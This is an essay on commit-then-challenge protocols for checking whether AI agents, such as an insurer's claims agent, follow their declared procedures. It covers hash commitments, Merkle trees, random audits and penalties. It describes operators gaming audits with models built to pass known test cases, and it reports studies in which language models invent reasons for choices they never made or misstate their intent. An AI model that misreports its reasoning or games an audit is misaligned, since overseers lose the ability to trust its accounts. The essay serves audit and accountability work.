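# Commit-then-challenge protocols for holding AI agents to their stated reasoning

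## The problem and the three steps of the protocol

A commit-then-challenge protocol checks a decision-maker whose workings an outsider cannot read directly. The decision-maker first records how it decides, in a form it cannot later alter. An outsider then chooses what to test, and the decision-maker must answer from that record. For AI, the protocol tests an agent, which is a model that makes decisions or takes actions, together with the software that runs it. The operator is the company or public body that runs the agent and holds its files.

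No standard protocol goes by this name. Most of the techniques come from cryptography. Lawyers and computer scientists who write about accountable algorithms came up with the idea of using them to hold automated decisions to a declared rule. Research on whether language models' explanations of their own reasoning are accurate has developed mostly separately from both. Combining all three for AI agents is still a proposal.

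Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 10,000 claims a month. The insurer declares that the agent denies a claim only when the policy has lapsed or excludes that kind of damage, and that it never uses the postcode. This is the declared procedure, meaning the rule, program, model or line of reasoning that the insurer says the agent uses to decide claims. A customer whose claim for water damage is denied suspects that the agent treats claims from her district less favourably. Publishing the full rule would not resolve her suspicion because, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), people can still wonder whether the disclosed rule was the one used in their own case.

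### Reasons that come after the question

Suppose a regulator takes up a policyholder's complaint and asks why an insurer's AI agent denied her claim for a wet kitchen floor. The insurer has two weeks to reply, and it already has the decision and the claim file. Many policies exclude gradual leaks, and the file will usually contain something that looks like one. An employee could use that to write a plausible explanation, and so could the agent if given the file and asked. The explanation will agree with the decision because its writer already knew the decision, and it would read the same if the agent had based the denial entirely on her postcode.

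Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, turned this into a proof. Their analogy is a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives them some other reason. In the formal version a company decides case *x* with a rule *C* that uses a forbidden feature, and gets the decision *y*. It then looks for a second rule *C′* that uses only permitted features and satisfies *C′(x) = y*, and it explains *C′*. Such a rule always exists, since it has to give the right answer at only one point. The crudest one refuses this customer and accepts everybody else; Le Merrer and Trédan also show how to get more plausible ones out of decision trees. The customer can confirm that the explanation fits her facts and fits the outcome, and both checks pass. She cannot see whether the company applies *C′* to anyone else. (It doesn't.)

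A milder form of this problem arose long ago in insurance law. *Mending the Hold in Florida* (Laurato, 2009) traces the remedy to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Railway Co. v. McCarthy* (1878). A railway had refused to carry a man's cattle on the agreed day and told him it was short of cars. Once he sued, it argued that a West Virginia law forbade Sunday shipments anyway. The Court called this an afterthought, presumed that the first reason was the real one, and held that a party "cannot, after litigation has begun, change his ground". The rule is called "mend the hold", a wrestling term for getting a better grip.

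The doctrine has limits. In a 1990 case two insurers first argued that a bank's directors had behaved so badly that the law forbade any payout. When the bank sued, they argued instead that the directors had done nothing wrong and the bank had settled too early. Judge Richard Posner's court held them to their original defence unless they had new information that they could not have obtained sooner. Not all American courts accept the doctrine. According to Midpage's *Genzer v. James River Ins*, a case summary, Oklahoma has not adopted the version that ties an insurer to the reasons it gave before a lawsuit. Even where the doctrine applies, it binds an insurer only from the denial letter onward. The insurer writes that letter after making its decision, so it can tailor its first reason to the decision as easily as a later one. A commit-then-challenge protocol fixes the reasoning before the claim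 comes in.

### Commit, challenge, respond

The first step is to commit. Before the month begins, the insurer computes a commitment from its declaration, the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves) and the instructions it gives the model. A commitment is a short value that fixes the data without revealing them, so the insurer can't later pass off different contents as the originals. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed document in safe keeping, and suggest publishing the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. As each claim comes through, the insurer then commits to the input and the outcome. Kroll and colleagues' commitments cover only the decision policy, the input and the outcome. For an agent that writes out its reasons, the insurer would also have to commit to that text at the time of the decision.

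The next step is the challenge, a question or random choice that the verifier makes after the commitment. The regulator might draw 300 claims at random. It might also take the kitchen claim, change the postcode to one across town, and ask what the committed model does with it. An input changed in one chosen respect like this is called a counterfactual case. The order of the steps matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that sees the auditor's test cases before it commits to a model. The insurer can then build a model that gets those cases right and denies nearly all other claims.

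In the last step, the insurer responds. The simplest response is an opening, in which the insurer reveals the committed data, or the part in question, along with whatever the regulator needs to check them against the published value. If the data are private, the insurer can offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One example from Kroll and colleagues is a proof that a credit score would have been the same for an applicant of the other gender, and an insurer could in principle prove the same thing about a postcode. If the customer sues, a court can still order the insurer to reveal everything.

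In cryptography, the prover makes a claim and must support it, and the verifier checks it. Here the insurer is normally the prover and the regulator the verifier, though a customer could also verify, and in some protocols the model answers the questions. A good check has completeness, meaning that an honest prover passes, and soundness, meaning that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats these as two error rates and allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes.

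The two rates trade off, because more checks catch more dishonest provers but also fail more honest ones. Suppose the postcode changed 100 of the month's 10,000 decisions and, generously, that the regulator detects its influence whenever it examines one of them. One random draw then exposes the insurer with a probability of 1 in 100, and a false declaration survives 300 draws with a probability of about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. Now suppose the insurer is honest, but one check in a thousand fails because somebody mislaid or misread a record. If a single failed check is enough to reject the declaration, as in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol, an audit of 300 draws fails the honest insurer about 26 per cent of the time.

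### The operator and the model

The insurer's declaration may be false either because the operator cheats or because the model's account of itself is wrong. Cryptographic methods apply very differently to these two problems.

An operator can show the auditor one model and run a cheaper or harsher one on customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of swap among unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models. Of the 24 endpoints tested (the addresses to which a customer's software sends its requests), 45.83 per cent failed a "fingerprint" test, which compares the answers with those typical of the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions right through the official service and about 37 per cent through the three resellers under test. The researchers acknowledge that a failed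 fingerprint test is evidence but not proof of a swap, and grey-market resellers are hardly a fair sample of operators. Still, the resellers' customers could not directly check which model was answering, and the insurer's customers can't either.

An operator can also edit logs, and others may be able to as well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite, and Kroll and colleagues note that intruders commonly rewrite logs to cover their tracks. The value of a record therefore depends largely on the independence of whoever wrote it and whoever could have changed it since.

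The model can also misreport its reasons, even when everyone at the insurer behaves well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 language models choose the better of two replies to a user, then told them they had chosen the other one. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 had picked reply B and called reply A unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred A, it explained that A was "focused, clear, and relevant". Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4.1 and 33 per cent. When the first answer was a bare choice, with no reasoning for the model to look back at, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, while six models still rejected the false attribution almost every time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and picking between replies is very different from deciding insurance claims, so the percentages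 may not transfer, but there is still a risk that a model will give a fluent reason for a decision it never made.

Cryptography binds whoever holds the data, normally the operator. Here that is the insurer, which has the weights, the logs and the keys. The model has none of these and works from whatever text the insurer's software gives it. So a commitment can stop the insurer from quietly replacing the paragraph the model wrote about the kitchen claim, but it can't show whether the paragraph was true when the model wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes recording commitments to agents' messages, tool calls and human approvals on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, and concedes that this does not "prove semantic truth".

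### The argument in five premises

The argument that such a protocol provides accountability is roughly as follows. The insurer declares how its agent decides, and the regulator tests the declaration. If the insurer passes, the regulator may take the declaration as a true account of why the agent denied the claims it did. This conclusion depends on five assumptions, which the coming sections examine in turn.

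1. The declaration cannot change after the insurer makes it. Otherwise the insurer could add an exclusion in the week the regulator called.
2. The prover can neither foresee nor shape the challenge. An insurer that knows which 300 claims the regulator will draw needs to behave well on only 300.
3. A passed check shows that the committed procedure produced the output. A rule that merely agrees with the output, like the bouncer's excuse, should fail.
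4. The declaration is definite enough that some possible decision would violate it.
5. The stated reasons are those that produced the decision.

Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent for much of this, which they call procedural regularity. They want assurance that the same policy governed every decision, that the decision-maker recorded the policy before it knew whom the policy would affect, that anyone with the policy and the inputs could reproduce the result, and that no interested party controlled any random choice. They also state that a procedure can meet all of these conditions and still be bad. For example, an insurer that declared a harsh rule and kept to it could meet all four.

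A declaration needs more detail than one might expect to be definite enough to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "It never uses the postcode" is more specific but omits which version of the agent it covers, which months, and whose record shows what the model received as input. It also leaves unclear whether using a flood-risk score computed from the postcode counts as using the postcode. Even a well-specified claim may be neither supported nor contradicted. If the insurer has lost a record that the rule requires, Zhao has the auditor call the claim undecidable and name what is missing.

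The last premise is about what caused the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which deals with language models that account for people's choices, separates three achievements: predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and tracking what produced it. An agent that explains its own denial needs to track what produced it, but a regulator can easily mistake a plausible rationale for that. Suppose the regulator sends a plumber to the kitchen, and the plumber confirms that the leak was gradual. The denial was correct under the policy and the stated reason was true, but the agent may still have denied the claim because of the postcode.

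## What a commitment binds, and what it leaves open

Cryptographers worked out decades ago how to stop someone in the insurer's position from changing a declaration after questioning begins, and the method takes very little computation. It does not establish whether the committed data are true, complete or definite enough to test, and most of the difficulty lies in establishing that.

### Hiding and binding

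A commitment scheme is a function that takes a message *m* and a random value *r* and returns a short value *c* = Com(*m*, *r*). The insurer publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. To open the commitment, the insurer hands over both, and the regulator recomputes the function to check that the result is *c*. Kroll and colleagues call *r* the opening key.

The scheme is hiding if *c* reveals nothing about *m*. More exactly, suppose an observer picks any two messages of equal length and the insurer commits to one of them at random. The observer should be unable to guess which one from *c* alone and be right noticeably more than half the time. The scheme is binding if the insurer cannot find two different messages *m* and *m′*, with values *r* and *r′*, such that Com(*m*, *r*) = Com(*m′*, *r′*). With such a pair, it could publish one value in January and decide in June which rule to show.

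No scheme can guarantee both properties against unlimited computing power. If *c* reveals nothing about *m*, every possible message must have some *r* that produces the same *c*, and an insurer with unlimited computing power could search for an *r* that fits whichever message it preferred. Real schemes rely on such searches taking too long to be practical.

A simple construction uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the file is a one-line rule or several hundred gigabytes of model weights. The insurer draws a random 256-bit number *r*, known as a nonce, and publishes

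*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. To cheat, the insurer would need two inputs with the same hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts by brute force. The choice of function matters. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under the older function SHA-1. An insurer that still used SHA-1 could try the same trick with a harsh rule and a mild one.

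The nonce keeps the record hidden until the insurer opens the commitment. Suppose the insurer left it out and hashed only the claim record. A neighbour knows the customer's policy number and the format of the records, and wants to know how her claim went. He doesn't know the exact date (say 30 possibilities), the decision (two) or the reason code (20), which makes 1,200 candidate records. He can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the commitment. With a 256-bit nonce in front of the record, he would have to guess the nonce as well, and he can't. Each record needs a fresh nonce. If the insurer used the same one all month, opening a single record would reveal it, and the recipient could then start guessing the others.

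### One value for 10,000 decisions

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the insurer publish one commitment every month instead of 10,000. The insurer computes a commitment for each claim record, puts the commitments in order, and hashes them in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. It adds a label to the front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a claim record. It then pairs and hashes the results, repeating this until a single value, the root, is left. The 10,000 records need 14 rounds, which have room for 16,384, because 13 rounds would cover only 2¹³ = 8,192. The insurer fills the spare places with a fixed, publicly known blank and publishes the root along with the true number of records.

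To open the record of the kitchen claim, the insurer gives the customer the record, its nonce and 14 other hashes, one for each round. She computes the commitment from the record and the nonce, joins it to its neighbour's hash and hashes the pair, then repeats this step with each remaining hash up the tree. If the last value equals the published root, her record was in the tree. The 14 hashes take up 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. To show her an altered record, the insurer would have to find a collision somewhere along the path. One of her 14 hashes is the commitment to the next claim in line, which may well be from somebody on her street, so the nonce in that commitment protects that person's privacy.

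The tree binds nothing until the insurer publishes the root. If the insurer publishes it at the end of the month, an employee has up to four weeks to alter an awkward record. Publishing a root every day shortens that window, and printing the record's commitment in the denial letter closes it for that claim.

### What the insurer can commit to

A hash function works on any file, so the insurer can commit to very different kinds of declared procedure. These procedures differ mainly in what would count as breaking them.

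| Committed item | What would count as a breach | What the regulator needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A different model made the decision | A rerun or a proof, using the same input, instructions, software settings and random numbers |
| A program | The program gives another result for the recorded input | A rerun |
| A structured statement of intent, such as "action: deny; basis: policy lapsed" | The agent does something else, or the policy had not lapsed | The action log and the policy file |
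| A prose rule | The agent makes a decision that the rule forbids | Someone with authority to interpret the rule |
| A reasoning transcript | The insurer later produces a different text, or the text concludes "pay" and the agent denies | The opened text and the decision |
| An action log | An entry changes, moves or disappears, or the agent acts without an entry | The published root and outside records, such as bank statements |

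An ordinary program is the easiest of these to enforce because it gives a definite answer for every input, whereas a prose rule may give none for the inputs people argue about.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer commits in January to the rule "The agent denies a claim for water damage where the circumstances as a whole indicate that the policyholder did not take reasonable care." It opens the commitment in June, and the values match exactly. Three customers had each noticed a damp smell two weeks before the kitchen floor gave way. The agent denied the first claim because the customer did nothing, and the second because the customer tightened the pipe joint herself instead of calling a plumber. The third customer also did nothing, but the agent paid on the grounds that a damp smell is weak evidence of a leak. The regulator now resubmits the first claim with only the postcode changed, and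 the agent pays. The insurer answers this apparent breach by saying that pipes are older in some districts and that the age of the pipes is one of the circumstances.

Let *R(x)* be the set of decisions that the rule allows for claim *x*. A breach is a decision outside *R(x)*. For this rule, *R(x)* is {pay, deny} for every disputed claim, so the agent cannot commit a breach, and the insurer's commitment rules out no decision.

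A rule can be vague without any intent to deceive. Joshua Kroll, first author of *Accountable Algorithms*, points out in the summary of a talk that lawmakers often leave laws ambiguous because a precise version would be politically or practically impossible, and that people later argue over the meaning in court or in a legislature. An insurer that can't write a precise rule for similar reasons could commit to a vague one along with, say, 50 worked claims and the decision it considers right in each. The regulator could then compare new decisions with those examples, although the two sides could still disagree about which old claim a new one resembles.

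### *Accountable Algorithms* and the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues wanted to turn these tools into something a court could use. Their standard of procedural regularity requires that one recorded policy apply to everybody. They trace it to the American constitutional guarantee of due process. In 1894, the Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because general laws, not laws made to affect her individually, had determined her rights.

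An official can aim a rule at one person without naming her. According to Kroll and colleagues, giving extra weight to one postcode, one gender and one birth month would often be enough to single somebody out. A corrupt tax authority could also guess what a person's tax return will contain and write its audit rule to match. This becomes much harder if the authority has to publish a commitment to the rule long before the returns come in.

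Kroll and colleagues argue against relying on publication of the rule itself, because tax authorities and lenders often have good reasons for secrecy, software is hard to test unless somebody designed it to be tested, and a rule that changes constantly may be obsolete by the time anyone reads it. Publication also fails for any process that involves chance, such as a lottery, which is their main example.

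The U.S. State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery offers 50,000 green cards a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. A computer puts each country's applicants in random order and takes the required number from the top. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who take a win as a sign of secret work for the United States. The department had little evidence to show them that the draw was fair. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners. The department couldn't publish the applications, because many people don't want others to know they applied. The 2012 lottery gave applicants more reason for doubt, because programming errors and lax management led the department to announce the wrong results at first.

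In the proposed redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, well before the draw. It also commits to all the applications. After the draw, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. An oversight body can separately confirm that the code follows the statute, and no application becomes public. Kroll and colleagues say this works only if the department builds it in from the start. Nobody can add it later to a system that draws fresh random numbers from its environment.

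The random numbers need the same treatment as the code. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program compute all of them from one short number, the seed, so that anyone who has it can repeat the draw exactly. But an official who chooses the seed could try thousands in a few minutes and keep one that favours a friend. The department should therefore combine a value it committed to in advance with one it cannot control, such as the result of a public draw of numbered balls, and with something fixed about each application. An official could still rearrange the applications until the friend's lined up with a winning number, so the department must also commit to their order before the seed exists.

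The same problem affects AI agents, because language models normally generate text partly at random. Suppose the committed model would deny the kitchen claim in one run out of ten. If the insurer runs it 20 times, the probability of at least one denial is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, and the insurer can record that run and delete the rest. Every check then passes, because the weights and input are correct and the model really did produce the denial. To prevent this, the insurer could compute the random seed for each claim from a secret number it committed to in advance, a number the customer writes on her claim form, and an identifier the insurer cannot change. Kroll and colleagues propose almost exactly this for automated decisions in general.

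### How an operator can get around a commitment

An insurer can refuse to open a commitment, or say it has lost the nonce. The regulator then knows something is wrong but not what. The insurer may have committed to gibberish, or the contents may be embarrassing. Under the U.S. rules of civil procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. That intent is hard to show when the insurer blames a failed disk. A regulator could write into the insurer's licence that failing to open a record is a breach, whatever the excuse. The penalty would have to be at least as large as the one for whatever the record might contain. Kroll and colleagues prefer to avoid this problem with a zero-knowledge proof made in advance. A simpler precaution is to leave a copy of the nonce with a third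 party.

An operator can also evade a commitment by committing to several rules and later revealing the convenient one. An insurer unsure which of five exclusions it will want to apply can write all 32 versions of its rule and publish their hashes, which take up one kilobyte. Each hash is binding, but the insurer can still choose which version to reveal. The remedy is to allow one commitment per period, in one public place where everybody sees the same list, and to include that commitment in the record of every decision. A regulator can then check that all decisions in a period refer to the same rule. Operators do swap versions in practice. Kroll and colleagues report that many American jurisdictions have used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version.

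Omission is harder to deal with. If the insurer leaves 100 embarrassing denials out of the tree, the other 9,900 records still open correctly, because a Merkle path shows only that a record is in the tree. Customers are best placed to detect omissions. If the insurer must put the record's number in every denial letter and later supply its path to the root, a customer can check whether her claim was recorded. Even if each of the 100 has only a 5 per cent chance of checking, the probability that at least one will is above 99 per cent. People whom the insurer talked out of claiming over the phone never get a letter, so the regulator would need records outside the tree to find them, such as the insurer's call logs or complaints to an ombudsman.

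An insurer can also add fake records. Kroll and colleagues worry about "shills" in the visa lottery, invented applicants whose winning places an official could give to anyone. They concede that proving there are none is technically difficult, and point to work on verifiable electronic voting. An insurer could use fake records to dilute the real ones. If the postcode decided 100 of the month's 10,000 claims, adding 10,000 invented claims that it did not decide would raise the chance that a false declaration goes undetected in 300 random checks from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. A regulator can counter this by contacting the customers behind some of the records it draws.

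The most troublesome case is probably a false input. Suppose a plumber reports that a customer's pipe burst on Tuesday, but the insurer records that it had been leaking for six weeks. The committed model reads the insurer's record and denies the claim, as it should given that input. The input, model and outcome all match their commitments, and a cryptographic proof of this would be valid. To catch the false record, someone other than the insurer has to vouch for the input. The customer could digitally sign her claim form and photographs, the plumber could sign the report, and the insurer could commit to the signed originals. The insurer would have to do the same for everything else the agent consults, including any flood-risk score it buys from another company. Signatures only show who supplied the information, and the plumber could still be wrong.

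### Commitments in recent agent systems

Developers have begun to build commitments into agent systems, mostly for purposes other than checking reasons. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is meant to establish who is responsible when several agents cause harm together, for example when a language model directs warehouse robots and one injures a worker. Every message between agents includes its author, its content, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the author's intended effect, and the author's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. At regular intervals a recorder puts the messages into a Merkle tree, signs the root and links it to the previous one. The robot's manufacturer, the warehouse operator and the regulator all hold the same root, so none of them can rewrite the history.

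After an accident, Audita first discards any command that never had its intended effect. It then reruns the recorded events with particular commands removed, to see whether the accident still happens, and grades each agent's responsibility between 0 and 1. If either of two commands alone would have caused the accident, each gets ½. An agent is culpable only if it also broke a duty on the register.

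Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with some faults injected deliberately. They measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from a reference answer. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170 with access to the correct solutions and 0.159 without. Part of this advantage arises because the reference answer takes duties into account, as Audita does, and can divide responsibility among several agents. Without its duty rules, Audita's error rises to 0.408, the same as for an existing method that tests one message at a time. Du and Chen also tried a reduced version on an outside collection of 184 fixed logs, where reruns are impossible. It picked the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language-model judges.

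The tests of tampering are more relevant to commitments. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis assigned blame to an innocent party in all 450 trials. In the signed and sealed log, the forgeries failed verification and the verdict did not change. Deletions destroyed information, but the system flagged every one, identified who wrote the missing message, and widened its estimate of responsibility to allow for the gap. The system could not detect influence outside the record. When the agents did 31 per cent of their coordination off the record, it missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but did not assign that share to anyone else. All of this evidence comes from simulations.

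Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a signing key and that the system can be rerun exactly. Exact reruns require fixed weights and seeds, and a server that handles one request at a time, because processing several together slightly changes the rounding. For a commercial model on someone else's servers, a rerun gives only statistical evidence. The assumption about keys suits a warehouse where several companies distrust one another. It is much less useful to the customers of an insurer that runs all the agents and holds all the keys, since the insurer could write a false message from its own agent and sign it correctly at any time before the root is published.

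When Du and Chen kept the facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the registered duties, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. An operator that writes its own duties therefore has a good deal of control over the verdict, even if the log is secure.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses how an owner can show that its agent wrote the notes the agent keeps between conversations. When the agent could store a note in several equally good ways, the software prompts the model for candidates (four by default) with a preference weight for each, and uses a secret key to pick among them. It then hashes the context, candidates, weights, choice and a nonce, and adds the result to the session's Merkle tree. Each note carries its own path to the signed root. In tests where only the final set of notes survived, the verifier still recovered the owner's full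 40-bit mark.

Claims handling could borrow the idea of committing to the options an agent passed over. An insurer that later gave a new reason for a denial would then have to make it fit the rejected options as well as the decision. But the weights are only the model's own report of its preferences, and an operator could keep asking for new candidates until it got a list it liked. MemMark protects an owner against people who tamper with the notes, but a dishonest owner is outside its scope.

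*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) comes closer to a commitment to reasons. It is an Internet-Draft, a document anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not a standard, and it expires on 30 December 2026. According to its header, such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". Another individual proposal, the draft *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)*, would likewise bind the results of actions to agents' reasoning.

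Under Sato's proposal, an agent must file a short form before each action. In it, the agent names the action and the goal, gives its reasoning in up to 1,000 characters, and states whether it is following a rule, an instruction or its own inference. The agent also gives its confidence between 0 and 1 and indicates whether a human should decide. A separate enforcement component signs and logs the form before checking whether the action is allowed. The proposal permits three set-ups for this component, ranging from a software library inside the agent's own program (the weakest) to code running in protected hardware that holds the signing key (the strongest).

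An agent's stated intent remains open to rebuttal after the agent commits to it. Sato argues that an account of intent pieced together after the event is open to rebuttal and that "Committed intent is not," but concedes in the draft's security section that a compromised agent may file a form that misrepresents its reasoning. Agents can also gain from misreporting. One sample policy in Sato's 10 June version allows a payment only if the agent says it is acting on an instruction. The validation steps in that version check formats and identifiers, but not whether anybody gave the instruction.

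After the action, the component compares what the agent declared with what it did. In the version of 10 June, a mismatch halted the agent until a human stepped in, while the version of 30 June only requires a warning. Both versions compare only the name of the action. For the kitchen claim, the agent would declare that it was going to deny the claim because the leak was gradual, the component would sign and log this, and the agent would deny the claim. The component would record a match even if the agent had really denied the claim because of the postcode.

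## Why the challenge must come second and be unpredictable

A commitment stops the insurer from changing its declaration once the regulator starts asking questions. It doesn't help if the insurer saw the questions first, because the insurer can then, within the rules, commit to a model built to answer them. For any list of test claims, however long, some bad model gets every claim right, and an insurer that sees the list first can look for such a model. But if a model goes wrong reasonably often, nearly every random list of a few hundred claims will include some that it gets wrong, so an insurer that has to commit before seeing the list needs a good model to be likely to pass.

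### Passing a test by knowing the questions

Luck and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour in an audit can differ from its behaviour in real use. They took six public datasets used in fairness research, including records of loan applicants, and set aside 1,000 cases from each as an audit set (500 from one of the smaller ones). The cheating provider knew the audit cases and fabricated its training data around them. It then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, in the ordinary way. One such model scored over 99 per cent on the audit set but under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source, which is worse than chance, because the forged data taught it to give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. Another version of the attack produced models that treated men and women almost identically in the audit and decided almost entirely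 by sex afterwards.

None of this breaks the cryptography. The provider deploys the model it committed to, that model gets the audit cases right, and the provider could even prove that it trained the model correctly on the committed data. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data also regularly found nothing suspicious.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically. Three were open to attacks of this kind, and three more would be if the auditor used a public test set, as their designers envisaged. The remaining three resisted the attacks, but their proofs cover only the particular cases checked. The formal proof that the attack works covers only decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. Still, a large language model has ample capacity to memorise 1,000 test claims.

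### Committing before the auditor draws the sample

Most of these schemes prove that a committed model does well on one set of cases, but an auditor wants to know how it does on claims in general. Luck and colleagues include the general case in their definition of a secure audit. For accuracy, let ℓ(*h*) be the error rate of a model *h* over the whole population of claims, and let *t* be the highest rate the auditor will accept. Except with a small probability, a model with ℓ(*h*) ≤ *t* must pass, and a model with ℓ(*h*) > *t* + 2δ must fail whatever the provider does. The margin δ is needed because the auditor sees only a sample, on which a model slightly over the limit will sometimes score within it by chance. The definition also requires that the provider cannot change the model after committing to it, and that the audit reveals nothing else about the model.

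Their protocol meets this definition because the provider commits to its model before the auditor draws *n* cases at random. The provider then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model's error rate on those cases is at most *t* + δ. Since the model is already fixed when the cases are drawn, each case is an independent trial, and a standard bound limits the probability of either kind of wrong verdict to 2e^(−2*n*δ²). With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent can then pass any model with up to 7 per cent on the sample and be nearly certain that its true rate is no higher than 9 per cent.

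With a sample of 300 claims, δ has to be about 0.115 for the same confidence, so a pass would show only that the true error rate is no higher than about 28 per cent. A regulator needs far fewer cases to catch an insurer breaking an absolute rule, such as never using the postcode, because one clear example is enough.

The protocol works because the test data are independent of both the model and its training data. The provider usually sees the test data during the audit, so the auditor can't reuse them on a later model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, using more cryptography to hide the data even during the audit, or auditing continuously on real users' requests. Real claims suit an insurance regulator well because new ones arrive every month. But the insurer has already decided these claims and knows what is in them, so the regulator must instead keep secret which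 ones it will examine until the insurer has committed to its records.

Putting the steps in the right order doesn't fix every scheme. One of the nine certifies that a provider trained its model with a method that protects the privacy of people in the training data, but a provider can undermine that protection by tampering with the data, even without knowing anything about the audit. Luck and colleagues leave a remedy to future work.

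### How many claims to check

Suppose the insurer breaks its declaration in a fraction *p* of claims, and the regulator draws *k* claims at random after the insurer has committed to the month's records. Each draw misses the breaches with probability 1 − *p*, so the regulator finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 100 of 10,000 claims are breaches, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That chance falls to 26 per cent if there are 10 breaches and about 3 per cent if there is only one. The regulator would have to examine 9,500 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single breach. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence against widespread cheating but almost no evidence about what happened to one particular customer.

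The formula assumes that the regulator recognises every breach it checks. If it recognises only half of them, *p* is in effect halved, and the probability of detection falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. The formula also assumes that the insurer cannot guess which claims will be drawn. If somebody leaks 270 of the 300 claim numbers before the insurer commits, and the insurer makes sure that those claims are clean, only the other 30 draws can reveal a breach, and the probability of detection falls to 26 per cent. If the regulator habitually checks only large claims, the insurer can cheat on small ones without risk of detection.

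A regulator with some idea where the breaches are can do better than a purely random draw. Suppose 500 customers complain, and 50 of the month's 100 breaches are among their claims. One complaint in ten involves a breach, so a regulator that checks 30 complaints at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an insurer can often predict who will complain, and treat customers with lawyers more carefully than those without. Some of the checks should still be drawn from the whole month's claims for this reason.

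### What a penalty has to cost

An audit can discourage cheating without catching all of it, provided that being caught costs enough. Let *G* be the insurer's gain from breaking its declaration, *d* the probability that the audit catches it, and *F* the penalty. If the insurer keeps the gain either way, cheating is worth *G* − *dF* on average. An insurer that cares only about the average outcome will stop cheating when

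*F* > *G*/*d*.

Suppose each wrongful denial saves the insurer £4,000. A hundred of them save £400,000, and the audit catches the insurer 95 per cent of the time, so the penalty has to exceed about £421,000 to deter them. If the insurer makes only one wrongful denial, the audit catches it 3 per cent of the time, so the penalty has to exceed about £133,000, or about 33 times the gain.

A flat fine of £500,000 would be enough in both cases, but not for an insurer that wrongly denies 1,000 claims and saves £4 million. The audit is already very likely to catch an insurer with 100 breaches, so committing another 900 greatly increases the gain with little added risk of being caught. The penalty therefore has to grow with the scale of the cheating, which the regulator has to estimate from its sample.

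Large penalties also endanger honest insurers. If clerical errors make an honest insurer fail 26 per cent of its audits, as in the earlier example, an automatic fine of £500,000 would cost it about £130,000 a month on average. The insurer might then reasonably refuse to make any declaration precise enough to test. A regulator would therefore have to investigate a failed check before imposing the fine.

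The condition also assumes that whoever decides to cheat will pay the penalty. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a manager who collects a bonus for low payouts may have left by the time the regulator opens the records. Even a solvent and rational insurer weighs the penalty against its own gain, which may be far smaller than the harm. If a health insurer's agent refuses an urgent operation, the company might save £4,000 and the patient might die. A penalty above *G*/*d* makes such refusals unprofitable on average, but it doesn't protect a patient whose insurer miscalculates or takes the risk. Where harm is irreversible, somebody has to check every decision, not just a sample, before it takes effect.

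Any fine is paid by the operator, not the model. It gives the operator a reason to test and correct the model, but the model may still break the declaration in ways the operator didn't intend and doesn't know about. The operator could retrain the model whenever an audit finds a breach, but that would penalise only the breaches an audit can detect and might not correct the rest.

### Rare triggers

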